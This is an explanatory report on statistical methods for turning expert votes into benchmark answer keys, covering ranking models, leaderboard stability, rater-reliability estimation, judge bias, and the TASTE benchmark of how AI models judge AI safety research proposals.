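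On the original five ballots, the Mallows model ranks A first, as Kemeny does, but Bradley-Terry and Plackett-Luce rank B first. Bradley-Terry gives B a 58% chance of beating A, although A won that contest 3 to 2. When every pair has the same number of comparisons, Bradley-Terry orders the options by total pairwise wins, which equal their Borda scores. Plackett-Luce gives B a 53% chance of being an expert's favorite and A only 32%, although three of the five experts ranked A first.

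#### When experts form two camps

All three models assume that the experts share one set of standards and differ only by chance. Suppose instead that 60% of experts rank the proposals A, B, C and 40% rank them C, B, A, perhaps because one group values reliable results and the other values originality.

| Model | Fitted result | Actual ballots |
|---|---|---|
| Mallows | Central ranking A, B, C, which 26% of experts should give exactly; 10% should give the reverse | 60% and 40% |
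| Bradley-Terry | A beats B 57% of the time and C 63% of the time | 60% and 60% |
| Plackett-Luce | A and B are each the favorite of 40% of experts, and C of 20% | 60%, 0% and 40% |

The Mallows and Bradley-Terry models give the larger camp's ranking, and their numbers look like the product of careless experts rather than of two firm and opposed opinions. Plackett-Luce gives a stranger result, a tie between A and B, even though nobody ranked B first. If the camps were equal in size, Bradley-Terry would rate all three proposals the same, and Plackett-Luce would put B alone at the top.

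Test makers can detect this problem by comparing the ballots a fitted model predicts with the ones the experts cast. They could then report each camp's ranking separately or keep the whole distribution of votes.

### Bradley-Terry leaderboards

The best-known use of the Bradley-Terry model in AI is LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The users are members of the public rather than experts, but opposed camps cause the same problem.

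*Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with six models, *a* to *f*. In one population, 60% of users rank them from *a* to *f* and 40% rank them from *f* to *a*. In another, opinions are more mixed, and everyone's favorite is *a*, *b* or *c*. Both populations produce the same pairwise percentages, so Bradley-Terry gives both the ranking *a* to *f*. The top three include everyone's favorite in the mixed population, but in the divided one they are the three models that 40% of users like least.

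Haghtalab and colleagues call a list of the top k models locally stable unless more than 1/k of users prefer the same outside model to every model on the list. Stability in this sense doesn't depend on whether more votes would change the ranking. In the divided population, 40% of users prefer *f* to all of the top three models. That is more than a third, so the list is unstable.

To see whether this could happen on a real leaderboard, they took 20 leading models from LMArena's data and simulated users whose preferences clustered around 20 categories of prompt. When users within a category mostly agreed, the Bradley-Terry top four and top five were both unstable. When users varied somewhat more, only the top five was unstable. An alternative method, which adds models to suit users who are unsatisfied with the earlier choices, stayed stable throughout. Because the users were simulated, the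 result shows that instability is plausible on LMArena, but not how many real users are poorly served by the ranking.

The alternative method works for leaderboards because a list can include models that suit different people. An answer key for pairs gives each pair a single label, so if the camps disagree about whether A is better than B, the label can match only one camp's view.

#### Rankings that depend on a few votes

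Removing or reversing a few votes can also change which model ranks first on a leaderboard. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) found that removing two votes, 0.003% of the total, changed the top model on Chatbot Arena. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) used a different search on 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes and changed the top model by removing five votes or reversing three.

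These are worst cases, because the researchers searched for the most influential votes. Removing or reversing votes at random barely changed the rankings. It also took about 13 times as many changes, on average, to put one model above another by more than the margin of error. The result mostly means the top two models were nearly tied, so a label based on which one came first would be close to arbitrary.

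The ranking from MT-Bench, a smaller test with expert annotators, was much harder to change. Oyarhoseini and colleagues had to remove 92 of its 3,355 votes to change the top model. Huang and colleagues think the expert annotators and carefully written prompts probably explain the difference. They also found that fragility depends on the gap in scores, so a larger gap between MT-Bench's leading models is another possible explanation.

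### When a rubric contradicts the verdict

A rubric breaks a judgment into criteria. Test makers who use one can count votes on each criterion or votes on the overall verdict, and the two counts can disagree. Suppose a proposal deserves funding only if its question is important and its method is sound, and three experts apply this rule correctly:

| | Important question? | Sound method? | Fund it? |
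|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Expert 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Expert 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority finds that the proposal meets each of the two criteria, yet a majority rejects it. This is the doctrinal paradox, which the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager identified in court decisions in 1986. A longer rubric can make the conflict worse. If a proposal must meet five criteria and each of five experts thinks it fails a different one, every criterion passes by 4 to 1 even though all five experts reject the proposal.

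The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* describes a theorem by Dietrich and List that includes Arrow's theorem for rankings without ties as a special case. Suppose a rule accepts any consistent ballots, always gives complete and consistent answers, respects unanimous votes, and decides each question only from the votes on that question. If the questions are connected as in this example, the rule must always follow one particular expert.

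Test makers therefore have to choose between voting on the criteria and voting on the verdict. Rabinowicz and Bovens (2004), in *Democracy and Argument*, found that voting on the criteria is clearly better for reaching the right verdict for the right reasons. If only the verdict matters, voting on the criteria is still usually better, but not always. For example, if three experts are each right about each criterion 70% of the time, and all their errors are independent, the panel's verdict is right this often:

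| The proposal really meets | Voting on criteria | Voting on the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Both criteria | 61% | 49% |
| One criterion | 83% | 89% |
| Neither criterion | 95% | 98% |

Both methods are right about 81% of the time if a quarter of proposals meet both criteria, half meet one, and a quarter meet neither. But voting on the verdict wrongly rejects about half of the proposals that meet both criteria, because each expert has only a 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% chance of recognizing such a proposal. A larger panel would make this slightly worse, but it would improve the labels for every kind of proposal if the experts voted on the criteria instead.

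The calculation assumes the rubric is right. If experts reject a proposal that passes every criterion, they may have noticed something the rubric leaves out. It is also unfair to ask a model for an overall verdict and grade it against a label built from criteria, since the experts might fail that test too. Test makers who collect both overall votes and votes on each criterion can check how often the two conflict.

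### Checking whether the rule matters

Test makers can recompute their labels under several rules and report which ones flip. For the original five ballots, the result is:

| Rule | A or B? | A or C? | B or C? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise majority | A | A | B |
| Kemeny | A | A | B |
| Borda | B | A | B |
| Bradley-Terry | B | A | B |
| Plackett-Luce | B | A | B |

Only the label for A and B depends on the rule. A Kemeny ranking is easy to compute for short lists, since six options have only 720 possible rankings. *Electing the Most Probable Without Eliminating the Irrational* notes that finding one is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every long list, but approximations exist.

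The check is informative only if the rules can produce different rankings. *DashArena* (2026), a test of how well AI models build interactive data dashboards, ranked eight models by Bradley-Terry, by average win rate, and by Thurstone-Mosteller, a close relative of Bradley-Terry that uses a normal curve. All three gave the same order, which is reassuring but not very surprising. The test had 3,325 comparisons, close to the 3,360 needed to compare every pair of models once on each of its 120 tasks, and with such balanced data Bradley-Terry and average win rate nearly always give the same order. Adding Kemeny would have made the check stronger. In a more demanding check, which *DashArena* ran by removing one topic at a time, no model moved by more than two places.

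Flipped labels can change which model scores higher. Suppose a benchmark has 200 pairs, and Kemeny and Borda give different labels for 16 of them. Model A matches 150 of the 184 shared labels. On the other 16 pairs, it matches 12 labels under Kemeny and 4 under Borda, so it scores 81% under Kemeny and 77% under Borda. Model B matches 148 of the shared labels, plus 6 of the others under Kemeny and 10 under Borda, so it scores 77% and 79%. Model A therefore scores higher under Kemeny but lower under Borda, even though it matches slightly more of the shared labels.

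Test makers should choose their main rule before they see any model's score, so that they can't pick one that favors a particular model. They should also publish the individual ballots so that other researchers can try different rules, including ones that give more reliable experts more weight.

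## Estimating experts' reliability from their votes

The optimal weights for experts of unequal competence depend on how competent each expert is, which nobody can measure directly without an answer key. Several statistical methods therefore try to estimate the answer key and the experts' reliability together. They assume that an expert who often agrees with other good experts is probably good too. This reasoning is circular, but it can work if the experts make their mistakes independently.

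### Dawid and Skene's algorithm

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) introduced the best-known method for estimating experts' reliability from their votes. The paper developed it for patient records, where doctors can record different answers for the same patient and nobody knows the true one. The model gives each expert an error table listing how likely they are to cast each possible vote, given the true label. If the labels are "flawed" and "sound", the table needs only two numbers: how often the expert calls a flawed proposal flawed, and how often they call a sound one flawed.

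The algorithm has four steps:

1. Guess the labels, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct, fill in each expert's error table, and count how common each label is.
3. Use the error tables to work out how probable each label is for every item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new probabilities until they stop changing.

In step 3, the probability of label k for an item is proportional to

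πₖ × product over experts j of Eⱼ(vote | k)

Here πₖ is the share of items with label k, and Eⱼ(vote | k) is the entry in expert j's error table for the vote j cast. From the second round on, the labels are probabilities, so an item that is 60% likely to be flawed counts as 0.6 of a flawed item and 0.4 of a sound one.

Suppose experts A, B and C judge 20 proposals. The last column shows the result of one round.

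| Votes of A, B and C | Proposals | Majority label | Probability of a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed, flawed, flawed | 3 | Flawed | 98% |
| Flawed, flawed, sound | 2 | Flawed | 90% |
| Flawed, sound, flawed | 4 | Flawed | 90% |
| Sound, flawed, flawed | 1 | Flawed | 40% |
| Flawed, sound, sound | 1 | Sound | 60% |
| Sound, flawed, sound | 2 | Sound | 10% |
| Sound, sound, flawed | 4 | Sound | 10% |
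| Sound, sound, sound | 3 | Sound | 2% |

The majority labels ten proposals flawed and ten sound. A voted "flawed" on 9 of the first ten and 1 of the second ten. The figures are 6 and 2 for B, and 8 and 4 for C. For the proposal that only A called flawed, the two products are

Flawed: 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.036
Sound: 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.024

The probability that the proposal is flawed is therefore 0.036 / 0.060, or 60%, so A's single vote outweighs the majority. A's vote also outweighs the majority on the proposal that only A called sound.

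After this round, every label matches A's vote. If the rounds continue, A's estimated accuracy slowly climbs toward 100%, although 20 proposals are far too few to show that anyone is infallible. Dawid and Skene called the procedure "slow but sure", but it guarantees only a better fit to the votes. Adding a small imaginary count to every cell of the error tables keeps the estimates away from 0 and 100%.

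*The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) applied the method to crowd workers who chose the meanings of words in sentences, with up to 25 votes per sentence. Most labels came out with high certainty, even for words on which trained annotators had agreed poorly. An error table also makes biased annotators useful, even those who are always wrong. For example, if a harsh reviewer calls nearly everything flawed, a "sound" vote from that reviewer is much more informative than a "flawed" one.

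Passonneau and Carpenter point out that the method fails if too many annotators are usually wrong. The model would fit the votes equally well with all the labels swapped and all the error tables reversed, so the votes can't show which version is true. Starting the estimation from the majority vote leads to the version in which most experts are usually right.

The algorithm also needs at least three raters, because when only two raters disagree, their votes don't show which one is more reliable. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applied it to only two AI classifiers, but used 400 human labels to set its starting values.

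### Harsh and lenient raters

When experts give scores, a common problem is that some are harsher than others, as the grant reviewers were. The many-facet Rasch model, which J. M. Linacre set out in a 1989 dissertation, estimates this severity along with the quality of each item. For pass or fail verdicts, it says that

log( P(pass) / P(fail) ) = quality of the proposal − difficulty of the criterion − severity of the expert

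With more than two grades, the same formula gives the odds of each grade against the one below it, with an extra term for how hard that step is.

Suppose two proposals each get a pass from half of their reviewers on a criterion of difficulty 0. The first proposal's reviewers all have severity 1, and the second's are more lenient, with severity −1. Under the model, the proposals have qualities of 1 and −1. A reviewer of average severity would pass the first 73% of the time and the second 27% of the time, even though their raw pass rates were equal.

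The model can estimate reviewers' severity only if they score overlapping sets of proposals. If one group reviews only the first batch of proposals and another group only the second, low scores for the first batch could mean harsh reviewers or weak proposals. The model also sets the panel's average severity to zero, so its estimates can't show whether every expert is too generous. It assumes that each expert is equally harsh toward all proposals, so it doesn't fit an expert who is harsh only toward theoretical work.

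### Cultural consensus theory

Anthropologists who don't know a culture have a similar problem when they ask people about it. *Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) uses only the informants' answers to estimate both how much each informant knows and what the correct answers are.

In the simplest version, informant i knows a share Dᵢ of the answers and guesses the rest. On yes-or-no questions, two informants always agree when both know the answer, and agree half the time otherwise. Their agreement rate m is therefore DᵢDⱼ + (1 − DᵢDⱼ)/2, which gives

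DᵢDⱼ = 2m − 1

Suppose informants 1 and 2 agree on 74% of the questions, 1 and 3 on 70%, and 2 and 3 on 65%. The products D₁D₂, D₁D₃ and D₂D₃ are then 0.48, 0.40 and 0.30. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives D₁² = 0.64, so D₁ is 0.8, D₂ is 0.6 and D₃ is 0.5. With lucky guesses included, the informants are right 90%, 80% and 75% of the time. These estimates determine how much weight each informant's answers get.

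*Culture as Consensus* reports good results from as few as four informants in familiar domains. The method assumes that informants answer independently, that the questions cover one topic and are about equally hard, and that there is one shared set of answers. Researchers can test the last assumption by checking whether a single factor explains who agrees with whom. Test makers could use the same check to look for panels split into two opposed camps, which would often fail it.

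A "correct" answer here is what the culture believes. If an anthropologist asks which plants a community uses as medicine, the shared answer is right even if the plants cure nothing. This suits the forecast reading of a panel label. Under the truth reading, the method would score a widespread error as correct.

### When most of the panel shares a bias

Dawid and Skene's model has the same weakness. It assumes that the experts' votes are independent once the true label is fixed, so it can attribute agreement only to competence. If most of a panel shares a bias, the model rates the biased experts as reliable and anyone without the bias as unreliable.

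Suppose five experts compare 20 pairs of proposals. In 12 pairs the better proposal is also the better written one, and in the other 8 it is the worse written one. Four experts choose the better written proposal in 18 pairs each and slip twice, once among the 12 pairs and once among the 8, with no two slips on the same pair. The fifth ignores the writing and is always right. The majority chooses the better written proposal every time, so a simple version of the algorithm, with one accuracy figure per expert, starts from these estimates:

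| | True accuracy | Estimated accuracy | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the four biased experts | 60% | 90% | 2.20 |
| The unbiased expert | 100% | 60% | 0.41 |

The 8 misleading pairs get wrong labels, each with an estimated certainty of at least 98%. A test maker who dropped the expert with the lowest estimated reliability would remove the only good one.

A simple majority makes the same 8 mistakes in this example, but reweighting can also make labels worse. If two experts are unbiased and three are biased, the correct proposal wins 3 to 2 on a misleading pair when one biased expert slips and votes for it. This happens on three pairs, so a simple majority gets 15 of the 20 right. The algorithm starts from those labels and gives the biased experts more weight because they match the labels more often. Within a few rounds it reverses the labels on those three pairs, leaving 12 right.

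Newer methods for AI judges can have the same problem. In *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) add a weight for each judge to the Bradley-Terry model, so that judges who separate good answers from bad ones more sharply count for more. This brought rankings closer to human preferences on several datasets. But they warn that the weight is relative to the ranking the model has learned and does not measure objective correctness.

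Disagreement between graders can show that at least one of them is unreliable, even when the correct answers are unknown. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) examines 25 comparisons that GPT-4 and a benchmark's human authors had each graded as a win for one side, a win for the other or a tie. No possible answer key would make both graders right more than half the time on each of the three verdicts. The method doesn't identify which grader is at fault, and it gives no warning when all the graders agree on a wrong answer.

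### CARE and hidden shared causes

One remedy is to include shared biases in the model. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) assumes that AI judges' scores depend on an item's true quality and on hidden causes that affect several judges at once, such as a preference for long answers.

CARE starts with a table of how closely each pair of judges' scores are related after accounting for the other judges' scores. It splits this table into a few direct links between particular judges and the broad patterns that hidden causes would produce. For numerical scores, CARE-SVD extracts the separate causes from the broad patterns and treats the strongest as quality. For yes-or-no verdicts and preferences, CARE-Tensor sorts the judges into three groups that seem independent apart from the hidden causes, then uses the pattern of scores across the groups to separate quality from bias.

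Zhao and colleagues tested CARE on 12 datasets with 11 to 20 small AI judges. CARE-SVD had the lowest error on all six datasets with numerical scores, up to 26.8% lower than majority vote. On the other six, the judges chose between two verdicts or two answers, and the table shows how often each method matched the datasets' labels.

| Dataset | Majority vote | Dawid-Skene | CARE-Tensor |
|---|---|---|---|
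| Chatbot Arena | 51.7% | 54.6% | 56.4% |
| CivilComments | 69.1% | 73.5% | 74.9% |
| PKU-BETTER | 70.1% | 55.1% | 77.9% |
| PKU-SAFER | 69.8% | 54.8% | 73.1% |
| SHP | 62.6% | 61.2% | 69.5% |
| Summarize | 60.0% | 70.5% | 81.4% |

Dawid and Skene's method beat majority vote on three datasets and lost on three, two of them by 15 percentage points. CARE-Tensor beat majority vote on all six. These results come from models with at most 14 billion parameters, and Zhao and colleagues didn't test human panels.

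CARE must also identify which hidden cause is quality. It usually picks the cause that the judges share most. In the example with five experts, that would be good writing, so CARE would probably make the same mistake as the older methods. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human-rated items where this rule may fail. They also suggest choosing the cause that affects the judges most evenly, but this wouldn't help against a bias that nearly all the judges share.

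### When bias can be separated from quality

A result from July 2026 shows that for one common kind of correction, the votes contain no information about how much of a judge's preference is bias. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, studied a Bradley-Terry model with an added term for a visible feature, such as whether an answer is elaborate:

log-odds that answer a beats answer b = (θₐ − θ_b) + c × (xₐ − x_b) + κ

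Here θ is an answer's quality, x is 1 if the answer is elaborate and 0 if it is terse, c is the judge's bias toward elaborate answers, and κ is a preference for whichever answer comes first. Adding any number δ to the quality of every elaborate answer and subtracting δ from c leaves every predicted vote the same, because the two changes cancel.

For example, if a judge with no order preference chooses an elaborate answer over a terse one 73% of the time, the log-odds are 1. The elaborate answer could be better by 1 and the judge unbiased, or the answers could be equally good and the judge biased toward elaborate ones by 1. In tests with AI judges, making 26 times as many comparisons provided no information about how to split the log-odds between quality and bias. A program will still print a "debiased" score, but the split comes from a built-in assumption, usually that elaborate answers are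 no better on average than terse ones.

The correction helps when that assumption holds. In a test where Xu, Zeng and colleagues had made elaboration unrelated to quality, the correction raised the share of the five best answers that Llama-3.1-8B identified from 50% to 82%. Stronger judges such as GPT-5.1 found all five without it. On SummEval, a set of human-rated summaries where longer ones tended to be better, the correction lowered the share from 52% to 43%.

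Test makers can get the missing information by writing a terse and an elaborate version of the same content. When a judge compares the two, the quality terms cancel, leaving the bias. Test makers can also apply the correction only if the corrected scores agree with a few trusted labels at least as well as the uncorrected scores do. With ten or more trusted labels, this rule never applied a harmful correction in 6,000 trials, but even with 40 labels it applied the correction in only 59% of the cases where the feature was irrelevant.

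All 15 judges in these experiments were AI models, but the algebra also applies to people. Xu, Zeng and colleagues note that psychometricians already knew about the underlying problem. To test whether experts favor good writing, an editor could prepare a plain and a polished version of each proposal and give them to different experts. Testing for a bias toward a research method is much harder, because changing the method changes the proposal. Someone also has to decide whether the feature is irrelevant. If clear writing is part of what makes a proposal good, removing its influence makes the labels worse.

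### Surprisingly popular answers

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, ask each person to answer a question and also predict how many others will give each answer. Their method then selects the answer that gets more votes than people predicted, even if only a minority chose it.

Their example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Because it is a large and famous city, most people wrongly say yes and expect nearly everyone to agree. People who know the capital is Harrisburg say no, but expect to be outvoted. "Yes" therefore gets fewer votes than predicted, which makes "no" the surprisingly popular answer.

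The same could happen with a flaw that most reviewers miss. Suppose 30% of experts notice it, and the other 70% call the proposal sound and predict that 90% will agree. The experts who noticed know the flaw is easy to miss, so they predict that 75% will say "sound". The average prediction is 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 75 = 85.5%, but only 70% say "sound", so the method selects "flawed".

Asking people how confident they are is no substitute for estimating their reliability. Prelec and colleagues prove that the same votes and confidence levels can arise whichever answer is correct, even if everyone reasons perfectly.

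In tests on people with 490 questions, the surprisingly popular method made 21.3% fewer errors than majority vote. The reduction was 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge. The participants included 25 dermatologists, who judged whether skin lesions were malignant, and 20 art professionals, who estimated the prices of artworks. An average art professional had a 30% chance of recognizing that a $100,000 work was worth more than $30,000, but a majority did so only 10% of the time, because each knew that expensive works are rare and voted cautiously. The method corrected this by choosing a high price when only about 25% of the votes were for it.

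#### What the method assumes

The proof assumes that people share the same background knowledge, receive independent pieces of evidence, and know how votes would split if each answer were true. It also assumes an infinitely large group. In a panel of five, one changed vote moves an answer's vote share by 20 percentage points, which can easily exceed the gap between actual and predicted votes. The method tolerates some departures from ideal reasoning. For example, people who can't predict the votes and say 50% only push the result closer to the majority's answer.

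The method can correct a shared bias if the unbiased experts know about the bias. In the example with five experts, suppose the four biased ones each predict 90% support for the better written proposal and the unbiased one predicts 85%. The average prediction is 89%, but the actual support is 80%, so the method correctly picks the other proposal. If the unbiased expert instead expects the others to be unbiased too and predicts 10%, the average falls to 74%, which is below the actual support, and the method picks the wrong proposal.

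Prelec and colleagues recommend the method for questions such as artistic or scientific merit, but they tested it only on questions with checkable answers. The art professionals, for instance, estimated prices rather than judging merit. On value questions, an answer can be surprisingly popular just because people underestimate how many others share an unfashionable opinion. If 40% of ethicists accept a view when everyone expected 20%, the method would select that view, but the surprise would be weak evidence that the view is right.

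#### Trying it on AI models

The method looks less promising for AI models. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) proved in *Beyond Majority Voting* that, in their setting, it does no better on average than majority vote. They think this is because AI models have weaker shared biases than human crowds, so the method has less to correct. That explanation is hard to reconcile with Kohli's nine AI judges, which often made the same mistakes.

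Another possible explanation is that Ai and colleagues estimated the models' predictions from how often their answers coincided across many questions, instead of asking the models for predictions. Such averages can't show whether a model would predict that it is in the minority on a particular question. The method worked for Philadelphia because the people in the minority predicted that they would be.

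## Discussion and filtering: the TASTE benchmark

Test makers can try to collect better votes from experts instead of correcting the votes afterwards. They can ask the experts to discuss their disagreements, and then keep only the judgments the experts feel sure about. Baig and colleagues did both when they built TASTE, their test of how well AI models judge AI safety research proposals. They measured agreement at each step, which gives a rough idea of how much each step helped.

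### How the researchers scored the proposals

The AI model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Baig and colleagues started with 93 proposals that full-time researchers had written for a fellowship at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. The model inferred questions that might have inspired them, then wrote 80 new proposals for each question. AI graders and an AI agent, with some human guidance, narrowed these down to three per question. The final set had 135 short proposals for 45 questions. Each proposal included a problem, some research questions and a plan of experiments.

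The ten researchers who judged the proposals had between six months and four years of experience in AI safety. For each question, four of them scored the proposals from 1 (typical AI output) to 5 (as good as a proposal from an experienced full-time researcher) and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. Each researcher worked alone at first, then discussed the proposals with a partner and revised their own scores. Partners didn't have to agree. In one discussion, one researcher liked a proposal as a simple first step and the other found it unoriginal, and both kept their original favorites.

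Two separate pairs of researchers worked on every question, so each researcher's judgment could be compared with those of the two in the other pair, called the held-out researchers. Comparing partners with each other would have been misleading because people who have just talked tend to agree, as they did on the mock grant panels.

### Discussion helped only the confident

The table shows how often the held-out researchers preferred the same proposal when both proposals answered the same question. Ties don't count, so guessing would give 50%.

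| Confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All judgments | 53% | 49% |

At first the researchers agreed little more often than they would have by chance, and discussion alone didn't help, which fits the results from the grant panels. They agreed clearly more often than chance only on judgments they felt strongly confident about after discussion.

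Confidence was a poor guide before the discussion but a useful one afterwards. This may be because a researcher who has misread a proposal can feel very sure about it until a partner points out the mistake. Discussion may therefore help by reducing unwarranted confidence, and the number of pairs with a strongly confident preference did fall from 70 to 58.

Baig and colleagues also tested whether discussion works only because it combines two people's opinions. They averaged the strongly confident scores from before the discussion with the partner's scores. Agreement with the held-out researchers was 57%, no better than without averaging. The team concludes that the discussion added information that the separate scores lacked.

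That may be right, but the samples are small. With 58 pairs, an agreement rate of 68% has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, so its differences from 59% and 57% could easily be due to chance. The rise from 53% to 68% is harder to attribute to chance, though 68% is also the highest of six figures in the table.

Baig and colleagues also point out that agreement rose for all seven researchers who had strongly confident preferences after discussion. But six of them had only two to eight such preferences each. The seventh had 30, more than the other six combined, and that researcher's agreement rose only from 59% to 62%.

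#### Larger score gaps

Agreement also depended on how far apart a researcher had scored the two proposals. The next table covers only strongly confident judgments. It includes pairs of proposals that answered different questions. Researchers had scored these proposals on the same scale but never compared them directly.

| Pairs and minimum score gap | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
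| Same question, 1 point | 59% | 68% |
| Same question, 2 points | 46% | 83% |
| Different questions, 1 point | 54% | 64% |
| Different questions, 2 points | 59% | 79% |

A gap of 2 points should be more reliable than a gap of 1, because random variation is less likely to reverse it. Suppose a researcher's score for the same proposal varies from one occasion to another with a standard deviation of 0.7 points. The difference between two scores then has a standard deviation of about 1 point. A true gap of 1 would reverse about 16% of the time, and a true gap of 2 about 2%.

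This doesn't explain why large gaps were no more reliable before the discussion. Perhaps many of the extreme early scores came from misreadings, which the discussion corrected. But the 83% comes from only 18 pairs, so even the direction of some of these differences is uncertain.

### Why the researchers disagreed

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had an AI model, Fable 5, summarize 129 disagreements and sort them by their main cause.

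| Main cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations, for example about how well a technique would work | 23% |
| Different weight on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher didn't know about relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposals answered the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

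About a quarter of the disagreements came from misreadings or from not knowing about earlier work, both of which a conversation can clear up. Another 11% came from confusing text or an unclear link to the question, which better editing might have prevented.

The two largest causes are harder to remove. One is disagreement about whether a technique will work, which the researchers could settle only by running the experiment. The other is disagreement about how much weight novelty should get, which is a value judgment, so two researchers can understand each other and still disagree. Together they account for 44% of the disagreements, so it isn't surprising that a few minutes of discussion didn't bring the whole group to agreement.

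Baig and colleagues recommend giving future raters proposals from their own narrow specialties, because many of the disagreements were about how techniques would behave. This might help, but in the Norwegian grant data, specialists disagreed more than ordinary panel members did.

### Other ways to structure a discussion

The Delphi method, which Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer described in 1963, is one of several older procedures test makers can use to collect expert opinions. Experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers, and answer again, usually over several rounds. They don't meet, so a senior or talkative member can't dominate the group.

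In the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), experts give private estimates before and after discussing the question with each other, and the organizers average the second set. Baig and colleagues describe their procedure as similar to IDEA. The main difference is that they use one confident researcher's revised scores instead of an average.

The most encouraging result for discussion comes from *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds* (2018). Navajas and colleagues asked a live audience of several thousand people factual questions, first individually and then in groups of five. The average of as few as four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of thousands of individual answers.

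Those questions had checkable answers, so the experiment measured accuracy. TASTE can measure only agreement, which a discussion could increase by spreading a popular mistake. The method of Navajas and colleagues also depends on combining several groups that talked separately, so that the peculiarities of each conversation cancel out. TASTE had only two pairs of researchers per question, and Baig and colleagues needed one pair to check the other.

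### From scores to 92 labels

Baig and colleagues built the answer key by looking for pairs of proposals that the same researcher had scored, and then applying three filters:

1. After discussion, the researcher was strongly confident about both proposals.
2. The researcher's scores for them differed by at least 2 points.
3. No proposal appeared in more than ten pairs.

The first two filters left 166 pairs, but four proposals appeared in 21, 21, 36 and 40 of them. The third filter reduced the total to 92 pairs, made from 50 proposals. The proposals answered the same question in 18 pairs and different questions in 74.

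Each label is therefore one researcher's preference, and no vote decides it. For the 74 mixed pairs, the label comes from comparing two scores that the researcher gave while looking at different sets of proposals, so the researcher never had to say which proposal was better. A mistake in one of those scores could produce up to ten wrong labels.

Four researchers had scored every proposal, so a vote would have been possible. But judgments made with weak or medium confidence agreed with other researchers' judgments no more often than chance, so counting them would mostly have added noise. Using everyone's scores would also have left nobody to check the labels.

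### Model scores near chance

The held-out researchers agreed with this answer key an estimated 77% of the time. The 19 AI models that Baig and colleagues tested scored between 41% and 60%.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 60% |
| Kimi K3 | 59% |
| Grok 4.5 | 58% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 56% |
| Opus 5 | 51% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41% |

The models saw both proposals and the researchers' scoring instructions, and predicted which proposal a particular anonymous researcher had scored higher. Each result combines predictions made with the proposals in both orders, with and without the original questions. For some models, swapping the order changed the estimated probability that one proposal was better by as much as 25 percentage points on average.

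The original question also misled the models. The researchers told them to judge the idea itself and pay little attention to how well it answered the question. But when both proposals answered the same question, 42% of the explanations from five leading models relied mainly on how well each proposal answered it. Hiding the question improved these five models' scores on such pairs by an average of 17 points, though there were only 18 pairs.

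When Baig and colleagues asked five models which proposal was more novel, the answers correlated with the researchers' labels at 0.36 to 0.51, but hardly at all with the models' own preferences. Some models seemed able to identify novelty, but it apparently affected their preferences less than it affected the researchers'. The low scores therefore seem to partly reflect different priorities rather than an inability to judge research.

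Filtering the proposals may also have made the test harder for AI. AI graders had already removed most of the proposals they considered weak, so other AI models may have had trouble telling the rest apart, even where people could see differences. Grant reviewers also looked less reliable when the pool contained only good applications.

#### The sampling error

For a test with n independent items and a true score of p, the standard error is

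√( p × (1 − p) / n )

With p = 0.5 and n = 92, the standard error is about 5.2 percentage points. A model that guessed would score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time. Baig and colleagues likewise give a margin of about 10 points for each model.

Testing many models makes it more likely that one will do well by luck. If 19 models guessed independently, the best would score about 60% on average and the worst about 40%. The actual scores have a standard deviation of 5.1 points, almost exactly what guessing would produce. Model rankings on TASTE therefore mean very little.

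Fable 5 may still be somewhat better than chance. Its score rose from 48% to 60% when it did more reasoning, and it reached 69% on the 74 pairs from different questions when it could see the questions. Luck is a less plausible explanation for the 69%, even with so many models tested. But Fable 5 scored only 31% on the 18 pairs from the same question.

These calculations treat the pairs as independent, but many aren't. Four proposals each appear in ten pairs, making up 40 of the 92. Suppose a model's results on the ten pairs that share one of these proposals have an average correlation of 0.3. The 92 pairs then provide about as much information as 42 independent ones, and the margin of error grows from 10 points to 15.

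Small changes to the test also shift the model scores a lot. Opus 5 scored 51% when predicting the researcher's score but 62% when giving its own preference. Haiku 4.5 dropped from 56% to 40% when the four recurring proposals were removed.

Newer models haven't clearly done better. In Baig and colleagues' tests, Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, scored 56%, while Opus 5, released in July 2026, scored 51%. Seven of the 19 models scored below 50%, but a model that guessed would score below 50% about half the time. Only a score under about 40% would be decent evidence that a model prefers what the researchers dislike.

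AI models can do much better on other tests of research judgment. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) graded models on the results of the experiments they designed, and the best model beat the expert baseline.

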